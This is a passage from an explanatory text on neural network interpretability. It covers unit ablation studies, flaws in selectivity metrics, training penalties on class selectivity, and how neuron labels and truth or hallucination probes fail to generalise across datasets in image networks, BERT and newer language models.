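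The other classes behaved similarly. Deleting a class's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while deleting the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Since there were 365 classes and only 512 units, the average unit must belong to about 14 of these groups of 20. The units that were important to many classes also matched visual concepts best, while those important to one class or none were harder to interpret. This makes sense if a snow unit can help to identify any snowy scene. So the most interpretable units in this network were important to many classes, whereas the DeepMind blog post had taken "interpretable" to mean specialized in a single class.

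In the ski-resort experiment, the team selected units by their effect and looked at their labels afterwards. In another experiment, on a network that generates pictures of churches, they started from the labels and set to zero the 20 units whose activity best matched the trees in the pictures. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures, while buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The labels correctly predicted the effect of deleting the units, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also have contributed to trees.

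### A small benefit to one class

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, studied layers closer to the output, where units tend to be more selective. They deleted units one at a time from two layers of AlexNet and two of VGG-19, each with 4,096 units, and measured the change in loss on 5,000 ImageNet images. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19 in the earlier layer, and about −0.1 for both networks in the later layer. Each correlation was computed within a single layer, so mixing layers can't have produced the negative relationship.

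This seems to contradict Amjad and colleagues, who found that selective neurons generally mattered more within a layer. The number of classes may partly explain the difference. A 23-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points when there are ten classes, but by only 0.023 points when there are 1,000. The same selective neuron could therefore look important in Amjad and colleagues' networks and useless in those of Kanda and colleagues. The number of classes is unlikely to be the only reason, because one team deleted neurons cumulatively and the other deleted them one at a time.

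Kanda and colleagues found 597 units in one layer of AlexNet that were more selective than the median and whose deletion slightly lowered the total loss. Deleting one of these units typically made the network worse on the class that activated the unit most and better on the others. The improvement on the other classes partly results from the selection, because the team picked units whose deletion helped overall. The harm to the unit's top class is more informative, because the selection did not favour it. Both effects were very small, as expected from deleting one of 4,096 units.

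The team also deleted many units at once and varied the proportion of selective units among those that remained. The networks performed best with a mixture. They performed worse with only the less selective units, even though deleting one of these individually did more damage than deleting a selective one. Ranking units by the effect of single deletions is therefore a poor way to choose which set to keep.

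Specialised units also appear in networks that process text. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (Xin, Lin and Yu, 2019) studied LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running memory of it. Dropping an arbitrary neuron had little effect on overall accuracy, but dropping neurons specialised for a label significantly reduced accuracy on that label. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) reported a more extreme case. Deleting one unit reduced accuracy on the harder tests of subject-verb agreement to about chance for plural subjects, and deleting another did the same for singular subjects.

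### Are the selective units really selective?

All these comparisons depend on how researchers decide which units are selective. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, compared several measures on AlexNet and found that they gave very different results. The selectivity index that DeepMind had used averaged about 0.85 in the network's two fully connected hidden layers, but it still averaged above 0.82 when recalculated for the class that activated each unit second most strongly. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, although orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most. A unit with a high index for one class can therefore still respond to others.

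Gale and colleagues also constructed an artificial case in which the index is far too low. A unit that outputs 0.9 for one class and 0.8 for all the others separates that class perfectly, but its index is only 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06. They suggested that flaws like these might explain why the DeepMind team found no special importance in selective units. The flaws could well have obscured a real relationship, since random errors in a measure make its correlations look weaker. But mutual information, which doesn't share these flaws, was also a poor predictor in the DeepMind experiments, so the flaws can't fully explain the result.

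Precision can also mislead, because it leaves out recall, the share of the class that the unit catches. AlexNet's Monarch butterfly unit has a precision of 98% but a recall of only about 5%. The recall is low almost entirely because only the top 60 pictures count. Even a perfect detector would catch at most 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs, which is also about 5%.

A fairer test lets that length vary. Gale and colleagues looked for the activation threshold that maximised informedness, which is recall plus the share of other pictures below the threshold, minus 1. The Monarch unit scored 0.82. Since neither term can exceed 1, the unit must have been above the threshold for at least 82% of Monarchs and below it for at least 82% of other pictures. Monarchs are so rare in the dataset that the unit can't reliably identify one on its own, but the next layer could combine the unit's evidence with evidence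 from other units.

Bau and colleagues applied a similar test to a unit in VGG-16 that they labelled an airplane detector. They had trained the network only on scenes, but a threshold on this unit separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet pictures with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares that go into informedness, so the Monarch unit's score of 0.82 corresponds to 91%. The Monarch unit, which Gale and colleagues refused to call a detector, therefore did slightly better than the airplane unit. The comparison is rough, because the networks and classes differ and Gale and colleagues used only pictures that AlexNet had classified correctly. Still, much of the disagreement over "object detectors" seems to be about how accurate a unit has to be to count as one.

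Gale and colleagues accepted Zhou's team's finding that deleting selective units tends to hurt recognition of the corresponding classes most. They took this as evidence that such units respond to features more common in one class than in others, not that they detect whole objects. The bed unit fits this description well, since it can be important for recognising youth hostels without being a youth hostel detector.

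### Predicting which units matter

A unit's activity level also matters, and the selectivity index ignores it. Averages of 0.02 for one class and 0.001 for the rest give the same index as averages of 20 and 1, although the first unit may be too quiet to affect the next layer. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, studied four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each class, they measured how much more active each unit was for that class than for others, and how active it was on average. They divided each layer into 16 equal-sized groups by these two numbers, deleted one group at a time, and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

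Deleting the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage in all four networks, often by a wide margin. In one layer of AlexNet, it lowered the rank of the correct answer for pictures of bookcases by nearly 300 places out of 1,000. For juncos, a kind of bird, no deletion lowered the rank by more than 60 places. Deleting selective but less active groups often did little damage. A study that ranks units by selectivity alone puts these groups together, which may be why it finds only a weak relationship between selectivity and damage. But setting very active units to zero also changes the next layer's input more, so some of the damage may come from that disturbance and not from lost information about the class.

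The team also trained simple classifiers (linear probes) to identify the class from each group's activations. The probes did well with units that strongly favoured the class, but also with units that strongly favoured other classes. Deleting those other units had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. Researchers can therefore find it easy to extract information about a class from units that the network doesn't need for recognising it.

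Better measures of selectivity do not yet reliably predict the effects of deletion. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, tested four measures of face selectivity on a version of VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. They chose this network because deleting certain feature maps was already known to impair face recognition more than object recognition. Up to 20% of individual units were face-selective by one measure, but at most 3% were by the other three. When the researchers ranked whole feature maps in the last convolutional layer, the measure that best matched the ranking from deletions was a simple index of the kind DeepMind had used, and its correlation was only 0.29 in absolute value, which accounts for about 8% of the variation.

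Both sides of the original dispute agree that deleting one unit usually changes overall accuracy very little. Later experiments showed that accuracy on particular classes can fall much more, especially when several units are deleted at once. Attempts to identify the responsible units from their responses alone have been less successful. To find out which units a class depends on, researchers still have to delete units, preferably in groups, and measure the drop in accuracy on new pictures.

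## Do networks need class-selective neurons at all?

Ablation can't show whether networks need class-selective neurons, because it removes a neuron from a network that learned its other weights with that neuron in place. If accuracy falls, this particular network relied on the neuron, but a network trained differently might have recognised the same pictures another way. Accuracy may also not fall simply because other neurons do the same job.

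Suppose a layer has to tell eight classes apart. It could use eight units that each output 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, which gives every unit a selectivity index of 1. Or it could use three units that each output 1 for four of the classes and 0 for the other four, since three on-off units have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each of these units has an index of (1 − 3/7) / (1 + 3/7) = 0.4. Both layers separate the classes perfectly. Deleting units could damage either network, but it would not show that the other design was possible.

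To find out whether networks need class-selective neurons, researchers have to change the training. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, then at Facebook, did this by controlling selectivity directly.

### A penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos added a second term to the usual classification loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

They averaged the selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that the layers with the most units would not dominate. The experimenter chooses α, which penalises selectivity when negative and rewards it when positive. With α = −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. Reducing the selectivity to 0.22 then lowers the total loss if the classification loss rises by less than 0.13. They exempted the output layer because its units represent classes by design.

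The pair trained 20 networks at each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 classes, an 18-layer ResNet reached 51.57% accuracy without the penalty. At α = −1, mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With a stronger penalty, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. When selectivity fell below about 0.10, the network did increasingly worse than one trained without the penalty.

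On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy but did little harm. A 20-layer ResNet had a mean selectivity of 0.22 and lost no accuracy when the penalty reduced this by a factor of about 2.5. Reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. A network similar to VGG-16 lost half a percentage point when its selectivity fell to a fifth of its original value, and about one point when it fell to a tenth.

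These figures are means, so a few units could still be highly selective. The 20-layer ResNet kept a mean of roughly 0.09 after the harmless cut, which would result if 9% of its units had an index of 1 and the rest had 0. The larger cut leaves a mean of about 0.01, so at most around 1% of units could be fully selective. The experiments therefore show that networks can lose most of their class selectivity without performing worse, and nearly all of it with a small drop in performance.

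Rewarding selectivity instead lowered accuracy, even at the smallest positive α, and at α = 5 the 18-layer ResNet's accuracy was down to about 25%. The comparison at weak settings is more informative than this collapse, because rewarding almost anything that strongly could interfere with a network's learning to classify. At a strength of 0.1, the 18-layer ResNet was more accurate when selectivity was penalised and less accurate when it was rewarded. In the 20-layer ResNet, the reward also left many units permanently stuck at zero. Leavitt and Morcos switched to an activation function that prevents this, but accuracy still collapsed.

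The effect also depended on the layer. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and made little or no difference on CIFAR-10. Penalising it in only the last three raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by less than half a percentage point, over a narrow range of settings, and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks therefore seem to need selectivity less in their early layers than in their later ones.

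### Did the selectivity disappear or move?

A network could lower its selectivity index without becoming less selective. If it added 10 to every output of a unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else, the index would drop from 0.8 to about 0.04. The unit would still distinguish cats just as well, and the next layer could subtract the 10. But this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty also lowered precision, which depends only on a unit's top-activating images. Adding a constant doesn't change which images those are.

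The network could also spread selectivity over several neurons. For example, with only two classes, cats and dogs, one neuron might output 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, and another 1 for cats and 2 for dogs. Each has a selectivity index of only 0.33. But twice the first output minus the second is 3 for cats and 0 for dogs, so this direction is perfectly selective.

Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding the weighted combinations of neurons in one that correlate best with combinations in the other. The result doesn't change if a network only rotates or remixes its activity, as in the cat-and-dog example. If the penalty had caused only remixing, penalised networks should have resembled ordinary networks as closely as they resembled one another. They resembled ordinary networks less closely than that at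 every setting except the weakest one for the 18-layer ResNet. This shows that the penalty did more than remix the activity, but it doesn't show that selectivity was what changed.

The second check measured selectivity itself by searching each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. These directions were always more selective than the neurons, as expected from a search for the maximum. But their selectivity, averaged over the whole network, fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had removed some selectivity rather than just moving it from neurons to other directions.

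In the last two convolutional layers, however, the search recovered about the same selectivity no matter how strong the penalty was. This is probably unavoidable. An output unit computes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer below, and in an accurate network the sum for "cat" must be higher for cats than for other things. A class-selective direction must therefore exist just before the output, whether or not individual neurons are selective. So the experiment shows that single neurons near the output needn't be selective, but it doesn't show that the network can work without selective directions there.

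### The first epoch

If networks perform as well with less selectivity, it is unclear why they learn so much of it. To find out, Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity in 50-layer ResNets during training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, the first pass through the training images. It soon fell back in the first three of the network's four main blocks but stayed high in the last. The team concluded that much of the selectivity in a trained network's earlier blocks is left over from the start of training.

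They then applied the penalty to those three blocks at a strength of α = −20. Networks trained with the penalty from the beginning did significantly worse than ordinary ones for as long as the penalty stayed on. When the penalty began after five epochs, the networks did almost as well as ordinary ones, and waiting just one epoch avoided most of the harm.

This qualifies the claim that selectivity is "not necessary". Leavitt and Morcos had mostly penalised selectivity from the start, but their best result came from a much weaker penalty (α = −1). Ranadive's team also found little harm from penalising early at that strength. A network can apparently tolerate mild suppression at any time, but strong suppression only after it has begun to learn. It may need selective neurons to reach a good solution, even if that solution works without most of them.

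Networks may still not strictly need class-selective neurons. When the team lifted the penalty on selectivity after four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20, so the bad start did no lasting damage. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 also adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the classification loss of about 6.9 for a network guessing among 1,000 classes. A penalty that large might disrupt early learning whatever it penalised. Penalising an unrelated property equally strongly would show how much of the harm is due to the loss of selectivity.

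Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons serve as a shortcut early in training. They found that early and late layers represented images similarly during the first epochs and much less so afterwards. An untrained network may behave almost like a single linear step, so all its layers could learn crude class detectors together before specializing. The team acknowledges that this is speculation, and nobody has shown how the early detectors help later learning.

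### Damaged pictures and deliberate attacks

Whether a network needs class-selective neurons also depends on the task. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks with their selectivity penalty and tested them on pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise. At α = −2, the 18-layer ResNet's average accuracy on damaged pictures rose from 13.5% to 17%, with improvements for all 15 kinds of damage.

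Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. In such an attack, someone with full access to the network calculates which small changes to the pixels will raise its loss most. Networks with low selectivity lost more accuracy under attack than networks with high selectivity. Training a network to resist these attacks also made its units more selective.

Leavitt and Morcos offered a partial explanation. A unit's sensitivity to small changes varies less from picture to picture in a less selective network, so an attacker can push many units at once. Random damage isn't aimed at the units that matter, and spreading information over many units may dilute its effect. A level of selectivity that is not needed for clean photographs may therefore help against an attacker, though Leavitt and Morcos cautioned that their results might not extend beyond convolutional networks that classify images.

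### Suppressing single-concept neurons in language models

In language models, which don't sort their input into a fixed set of classes, researchers have asked a similar question about monosemantic neurons, each of which responds to only one concept, such as Python code. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) noted evidence that these neurons are rarer in larger models and proposed suppressing them during training to improve performance. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, extended the idea to the initial training of language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and reported that it was effective. They also found that monosemanticity, by their measure, declined as models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

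*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) gave the opposite advice. It found no clear relation between monosemanticity and model size, and reported better results from encouraging monosemanticity while training models on people's preferences between answers.

The disagreement may be partly about measurement, because both sides rely on proxies. Wang and colleagues score a neuron's response to an input by squaring its distance from the neuron's average and dividing by the variance. A neuron that outputs 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest scores 99 whenever it fires, whether that 1% is all Python or a mixture of Python, Dutch and recipes. The team checked that neurons already identified as monosemantic scored higher than random ones, but random neurons are a weak comparison because few of them may fire so rarely. A better comparison would be neurons that fire just as rarely but respond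 to several unrelated kinds of input.

### Present, used and needed

In a blog post summarising the work on image networks, Meta AI (2020) compared selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. Meta AI argued that if networks without cat neurons can recognise cats just as well, "we shouldn't try to understand DNNs [deep neural networks] by focusing on cat neurons".

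A network trained to avoid cat neurons shows that networks can recognise cats without them, but not how an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, does so. The ordinary network may still rely on cat neurons, so a researcher who ignored them could fail to explain how it works.

Selective neurons are present if a researcher can find them, used if the network's output depends on them, and needed if no network could perform as well without them. A network can contain selective neurons that it doesn't use, as the exhaust comparison suggests, or use neurons that it didn't need to learn. Ablation tests whether a network uses its selective neurons, while the penalty tests whether networks need them. Ordinary networks do seem to use selective neurons near the output, as the deletions in the last block of Ranadive's ResNets showed.

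In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos made a broader argument that doesn't depend on this inference. They wrote that a striking picture or an intuitive label can make people feel they understand a network, whether or not it reflects how the network works. They proposed stating hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is too vague to test. A better hypothesis predicts that deleting neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that the more selective a neuron is, the more its deletion will reduce accuracy. It also includes a rival prediction that, if the network relies on combinations of neurons, deleting a curve-selective direction should do more damage than deleting any single neuron.

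This is good advice, and following it would have improved many of the labels discussed so far. But the paper presents its improved hypothesis as a test of whether selectivity is "necessary", while acknowledging elsewhere that ablation can't show whether networks need selective solutions. The proposed experiment would show what a particular network uses, which is more relevant to explaining why that network mistook a fox for a cat. Whether a different network could have managed without cat neurons matters more to someone looking for principles that hold for all image classifiers.

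## Why did BERT neurons seem to change meaning from one dataset to another?

Neuron 221 in BERT's final layer seems to respond to different things in different datasets. A researcher who reads the ten Quora questions that activate it most will probably conclude that it responds to questions about the meanings of songs. With Wikipedia passages, it seems to respond to events with dates, and with sentences from novels, the top ten share a third pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used this neuron to introduce the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, and then found the same problem in most of the neurons they examined.

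BERT's weights were the same each time, so the neuron applied the same calculation to every sentence. Only the sentences differed between datasets, but that was enough to change the label a person would give the neuron. A label based on Quora questions may therefore be wrong for any other text. This experiment tested whether a neuron's label generalizes, while the experiments on image networks mostly tested whether a labelled neuron matters.

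### What the annotators saw

The team ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text, or corpora, through the base version of BERT. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input, and researchers often use the marker's hidden state as a summary of the whole sentence. The team represented each sentence by this hidden state in the final layer, which is a list of 768 numbers. "Neuron 221" is a hidden-state coordinate, meaning one entry in that list.

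For each neuron they examined, the team collected the ten sentences from a corpus that activated it most. They did the same for directions with random weights, and also picked some sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set, without knowing which sets were random.

They found patterns for 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of random sentence sets. The top sentences for a neuron therefore tend to have something in common, but so do the top sentences for a random direction, which nobody had reason to think was meaningful.

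The 80% figure for neurons comes from only 25 cases across the four corpora, or about six per corpus. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 90%, so the two-point difference between neurons and random directions is meaningless. The difference between neurons and random sentences is much harder to attribute to chance.

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. If annotators find a pattern 80% of the time, and at most one per corpus, they will find about 3.2 per neuron, counting repeats. The pattern therefore usually changed with the corpus but sometimes recurred.

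This count depends on how broadly the annotators described what they saw. If they wrote "songs" for one set and "films" for another when "titles of creative works" would have covered both, a neuron with one broad meaning would appear to have two narrow ones. Ten sentences are often too few to show how broad a pattern is.

### Separate regions of activation space

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes for the illusion. One is that each corpus contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Quora questions resemble one another in form and subject, and so do sentences from an encyclopedia. BERT's hidden states reflect these similarities, so each corpus occupies its own region of activation space.

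Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar hidden states, which form clusters within each region. The sentences at the far end of a direction often come from the same cluster, and people can easily see what they have in common.

The remaining cause is that people, including the annotators, are quick to see patterns, but this can't explain much of the result. If the annotators saw a false pattern in 14% of the sets that had no real one, a reported rate of 80% would mean that about 77% of the neuron sets had a real pattern.

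An invented example with two coordinates shows how the separate regions and the clusters combine. In corpus A, which consists of questions, the hidden state is (0, 1) for questions about health, (1, 1) for those about cooking, and (2, 1) for those about songs. In corpus B, an encyclopedia, the hidden state is (4, 5) for sentences about songs, (5, 5) for biographies, and (6, 5) for dated events.

A researcher who sorts corpus A by the first coordinate finds songs at the top and calls it a song neuron. Another who sorts corpus B finds dated events at the top and calls it a date neuron. Both describe their own corpus correctly, but sentences about songs have the lowest values in corpus B, so the song label is misleading there. When the two corpora are combined, the song questions that led to the label have a value of only 2, which is lower than that of every sentence in the encyclopedia.

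*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper on a different interpretability illusion, attributes the BERT result to "subtle polysemanticity". A polysemantic neuron responds more strongly to several unrelated concepts, such as songs and dates, than to text in general. The example does not quite fit this explanation, because the first coordinate responds more strongly to a biography than to a song question. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by comparing the neuron's activations between corpora, as well as its rankings within each. Both explanations may be right, for different neurons.

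### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished three ways a model's activations can reflect a concept. A global concept follows one direction throughout activation space, so moving further along that direction means more of the concept, whatever kind of text one starts from. In the example, the second coordinate might represent encyclopedic style this way, although a researcher would need more than two corpora to be confident of that.

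A dataset-level concept corresponds to a direction in activation space only within the region that one dataset occupies. For example, a neuron can represent songs in corpus A but not in corpus B. A program that sorts Quora questions by subject could still use a song neuron that works only on Quora, as long as nobody ran the program on other text.

A local concept is shared by a cluster of similar sentences but doesn't steadily increase along any direction. The cooking questions at (1, 1) lie exactly between health and songs, so neither a high nor a low first coordinate indicates cooking. The top-activating sentences for a direction can't reveal a local concept whose cluster lies in the middle, and if the cluster happens to lie at the edge, they can make the concept look like the meaning of the whole direction.

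Top-activating examples alone can't distinguish a global concept from a dataset-level one, because both put the same kind of sentence at the top of the list. The paper therefore recommended repeating the search on several datasets.

### A test that needs no annotators

The team also looked for stable directions with a test that doesn't rely on human judgment. It checks whether a token, one of the words or word fragments BERT divides text into, becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increases.

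For example, suppose the sentences of a corpus are sorted by one neuron's activation and divided into five groups, from lowest to highest. If the token "song" appears in 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12 of every thousand sentences in these groups, the trend is monotonic because the frequency rises at every step. A trend that falls at every step is also monotonic. The sequence 1, 4, 2, 7 and 12 is not, because it both rises and falls.

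In each corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs had a monotonic trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four. The chance rate for a single corpus is about 1.7%, because only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five different numbers rise or fall throughout.

The observed rate of 1.9%, or about one in 53, should be compared with the chance of a monotonic trend in all four corpora at once. If the corpora are independent, meaning that the result in one doesn't help predict the result in another, that chance is (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million. The 1.7% figure is the chance for a single corpus, so its similarity to 1.9% doesn't mean that nothing survives a change of corpus.

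This comparison overstates the result, because trends within a single corpus are already far more common than chance would produce. A stricter test is to assume that trends occur at the observed rates but independently in each corpus. We would then expect about 0.3% to 0.8% of the pairs (0.23⁴ to 0.30⁴) to have a monotonic trend in all four corpora. The observed 1.9% is still two to seven times higher.

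Even this benchmark assumes independence across corpora, which is doubtful because rare tokens have erratic frequencies and seldom produce a smooth trend in any corpus, while common tokens may produce one in many. Suppose half of all pairs involve rare tokens and never have a monotonic trend, while the other half have one 50% of the time in each corpus, with a random direction each time. The rate in a single corpus would be 25%, close to what the team found. The rate in all four would be half of 0.5⁴, or 3.1%, which is more than they found, even though no neuron in this example has a stable relationship with any token.

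A stable concept should make a token more common at high activations in every corpus, or less common in every corpus. In the team's results, the pairs that always rose and the pairs that always fell add up to less than the total, so some trends seem to have reversed between corpora. The pairs that trended the same way in every corpus are better evidence for global concepts. They suggest that BERT has a few directions that are stable across corpora, at least for the frequency of single tokens, among many that are stable only within one corpus.

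### Other neurons in language models

The BERT study examined at most 25 of the 768 coordinates in one layer of one model. The team checked earlier layers only informally, though layers 2 and 7 seemed to behave similarly. They used only the hidden state of the opening marker, which BERT learned to use to judge whether one passage followed another. That task doesn't necessarily require a clear summary of what a sentence is about. Hidden states at individual words could be easier to interpret.

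In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) examined hidden-state coordinates at the position of a word, in all 12 layers. They adapted activation maximisation to text by letting a program search among mixtures of words, which don't have to correspond to any real word. For 924 coordinates, they compared the mixture it found with the single word in BERT's vocabulary that activated the coordinate most. On average, the best word produced an activation of 1.3, about 3% of the mixture's 42.5.

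The synthetic inputs didn't resemble words either. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. "Sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". When the team searched for inputs that activated groups of 250 to 450 coordinates together, it found inputs much closer to real words.

These findings support the view that single coordinates don't represent words, but the 3% figure is weaker evidence against neuron labels than it sounds. The synthetic inputs lie in a part of the input space that contains no words, so BERT never receives anything like them in practice. A label has to describe how a neuron responds to real text, and the neuron's response to these inputs has little bearing on that. The team also didn't test whether labels change between datasets. Their summary of the 2021 study describes the concepts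 from different datasets as "entirely unrelated", which overstates the original evidence.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also left out the neurons in BERT's feed-forward blocks, which most resemble textbook neurons. Each transformer layer contains one of these blocks, a small network with 3,072 such neurons in BERT-base.

Some feed-forward neurons may have meanings that are more stable across datasets. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied "next-token neurons" in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. The output weights of such a neuron closely match the model's representation of a particular token, so when the neuron fires, it pushes the model towards predicting that token. A label based on these weights doesn't depend on the dataset, unlike one based on top-activating sentences.

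However, a neuron that always promotes the same word may respond to very different contexts. Neo and colleagues found a neuron that promotes the word "number". One part of the network activated it in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and another part activated it in phrases such as "passport number". The label "promotes the word 'number'" would fit both, but someone who saw only the rankings might call it a ranking neuron.

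Neo and colleagues also argued that their method may avoid the illusion because they took their prompts from The Pile, a large collection that combines many smaller datasets. Each of the 50 sets of top-activating prompts they counted drew on at least two of these datasets, and 36 drew on four or more. This is reassuring, but it isn't equivalent to searching each dataset separately, because the strongest responses in a mixed collection determine the label and could hide a different pattern in a dataset where the neuron responds more weakly. The team acknowledged that the illusion could still occur and that they had studied neurons only near their maximum activation.

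### The same problem in image networks

Labels for neurons in image networks also change with the dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in an 18-layer ResNet that classifies scenes. They did this once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two collections of pictures in which people had marked the objects. Sixty neurons received very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

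The other labels were closer in meaning, such as "plant" and "potted plant", or "runway" and "airplane". Some of the conflicting labels were also weak. The neuron labeled "tent" on ADE20k had an overlap score of 0.042, barely above the threshold of 0.04, while its "bus" label on Pascal scored 0.279. A stricter threshold would have removed the "tent" label and the contradiction.

A program assigned the labels in this experiment, so annotators who see patterns too readily can't be the explanation. Differences between the two datasets' contents are probably part of it. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, so there are far more chances in Pascal for a neuron that responds to dogs to get that label.

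Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the neurons might be polysemantic. They found that a neuron's score for the label from the other collection was usually below 0.04, which seems to be evidence against polysemanticity. But the overlap score also depends on how common a concept is in the collection. Suppose a neuron fires on every horse and every pool table. In a collection where it fires on 980 patches of pool table and 20 patches of horse, its score for "horse" is 20/1,000, or 0.02. In a collection with the opposite proportions, its score for "horse" is 0.98. The neuron would get a different label from each collection, and the other label would score below 0.04, even though the neuron responds to both objects in both collections.

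The team also used a program to learn directions for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", finding one direction per concept from the ADE20k pictures and another from the Pascal pictures. The directions detected their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. This is weaker evidence than the neuron labels, because two very different directions can separate the same pictures if many units carry the same information. A fairer test of whether a direction generalizes is to measure how well it detects its concept in the other dataset.

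### Directions for truth in newer models

Researchers have run that kind of test on newer language models, often with directions that are supposed to represent truth. They train a linear probe to distinguish true statements or correct answers from false ones, and the probe's learned weights define a direction. These directions start with an advantage over neuron 221 because the training data specify the concept in advance, whereas people had to guess the neuron's meaning from ten sentences.

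Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained such probes on seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They used the hidden states of three language models with up to eight billion parameters and tested each probe on every dataset. Probes transferred well between some sets of general-knowledge questions, but performance dropped substantially for most combinations of training and test data. Training on all the datasets except the one used for testing did not solve the problem.

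The explanation looks much like the one for BERT. When the team plotted the hidden states, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the difference between tasks. They also trained sparse probes, which can use only a limited number of coordinates. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the selected coordinates overlapped, so a coordinate that helps predict errors in biology is usually not one the probe selects for arithmetic.

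The overlap figure may exaggerate the separation. If two coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them and may use a different one each time. The similarity between two probes' directions also correlated only moderately with how well they transferred (0.59), accounting for about 35% of the variation. The probes' poor performance on other tasks is more direct evidence of separation.

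A probe trained on one kind of statement can also give reversed answers on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. From the fourth layer, the probes were almost perfect on the simple statements. But in layers 4 to 10, they labeled nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

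One possible reason is that the early-layer probes had learned to detect whether the words in a statement are associated with each other. "Paris" and "France" are associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. Among statements without "not", this association matches truth perfectly, so testing only on such statements would not reveal the mistake. Whatever the reason, the label "truth" generalized at some layers and not at others, so an informal look at two earlier layers of BERT could not show how its other layers behave.

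Similar problems arise with feed-forward neurons that predict when a language model will hallucinate, or confidently state something false. In 2025, Gao and colleagues used general-knowledge questions to identify such neurons, which made up less than 0.1% of the total. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) repeated the procedure on five open models in six domains, including law, finance, science and moral judgment, then tested whether neurons identified in one domain could detect hallucinations in another.

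Vaddi and Vaddi scored the detectors by the chance that a random hallucination gets a higher rating than a random correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors averaged 0.783 within their own domain but 0.563 in other domains, only a little better than guessing. They concluded that different kinds of knowledge involve different populations of hallucination neurons.

The drop in performance is large and appeared in all five models, but the conclusion about separate populations is less secure. When the pair repeated the training with different random seeds, the selected sets of neurons overlapped by only 47% on average (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). Because the method selects such different neurons for the same domain, selecting different ones for another domain is weak evidence that the populations are separate.

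The experiment also counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including misjudging the tone of a financial news sentence or the security of a piece of code. These errors may have little in common with inventing a fact. If so, the detectors failed to transfer partly because "hallucination" covered several kinds of error, and no neuron could have matched the label in every dataset.

Changing the language can expose the same weakness as changing the subject. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found that features with machine-written labels missed the same meaning up to four times more often in Serbian than in reworded English.

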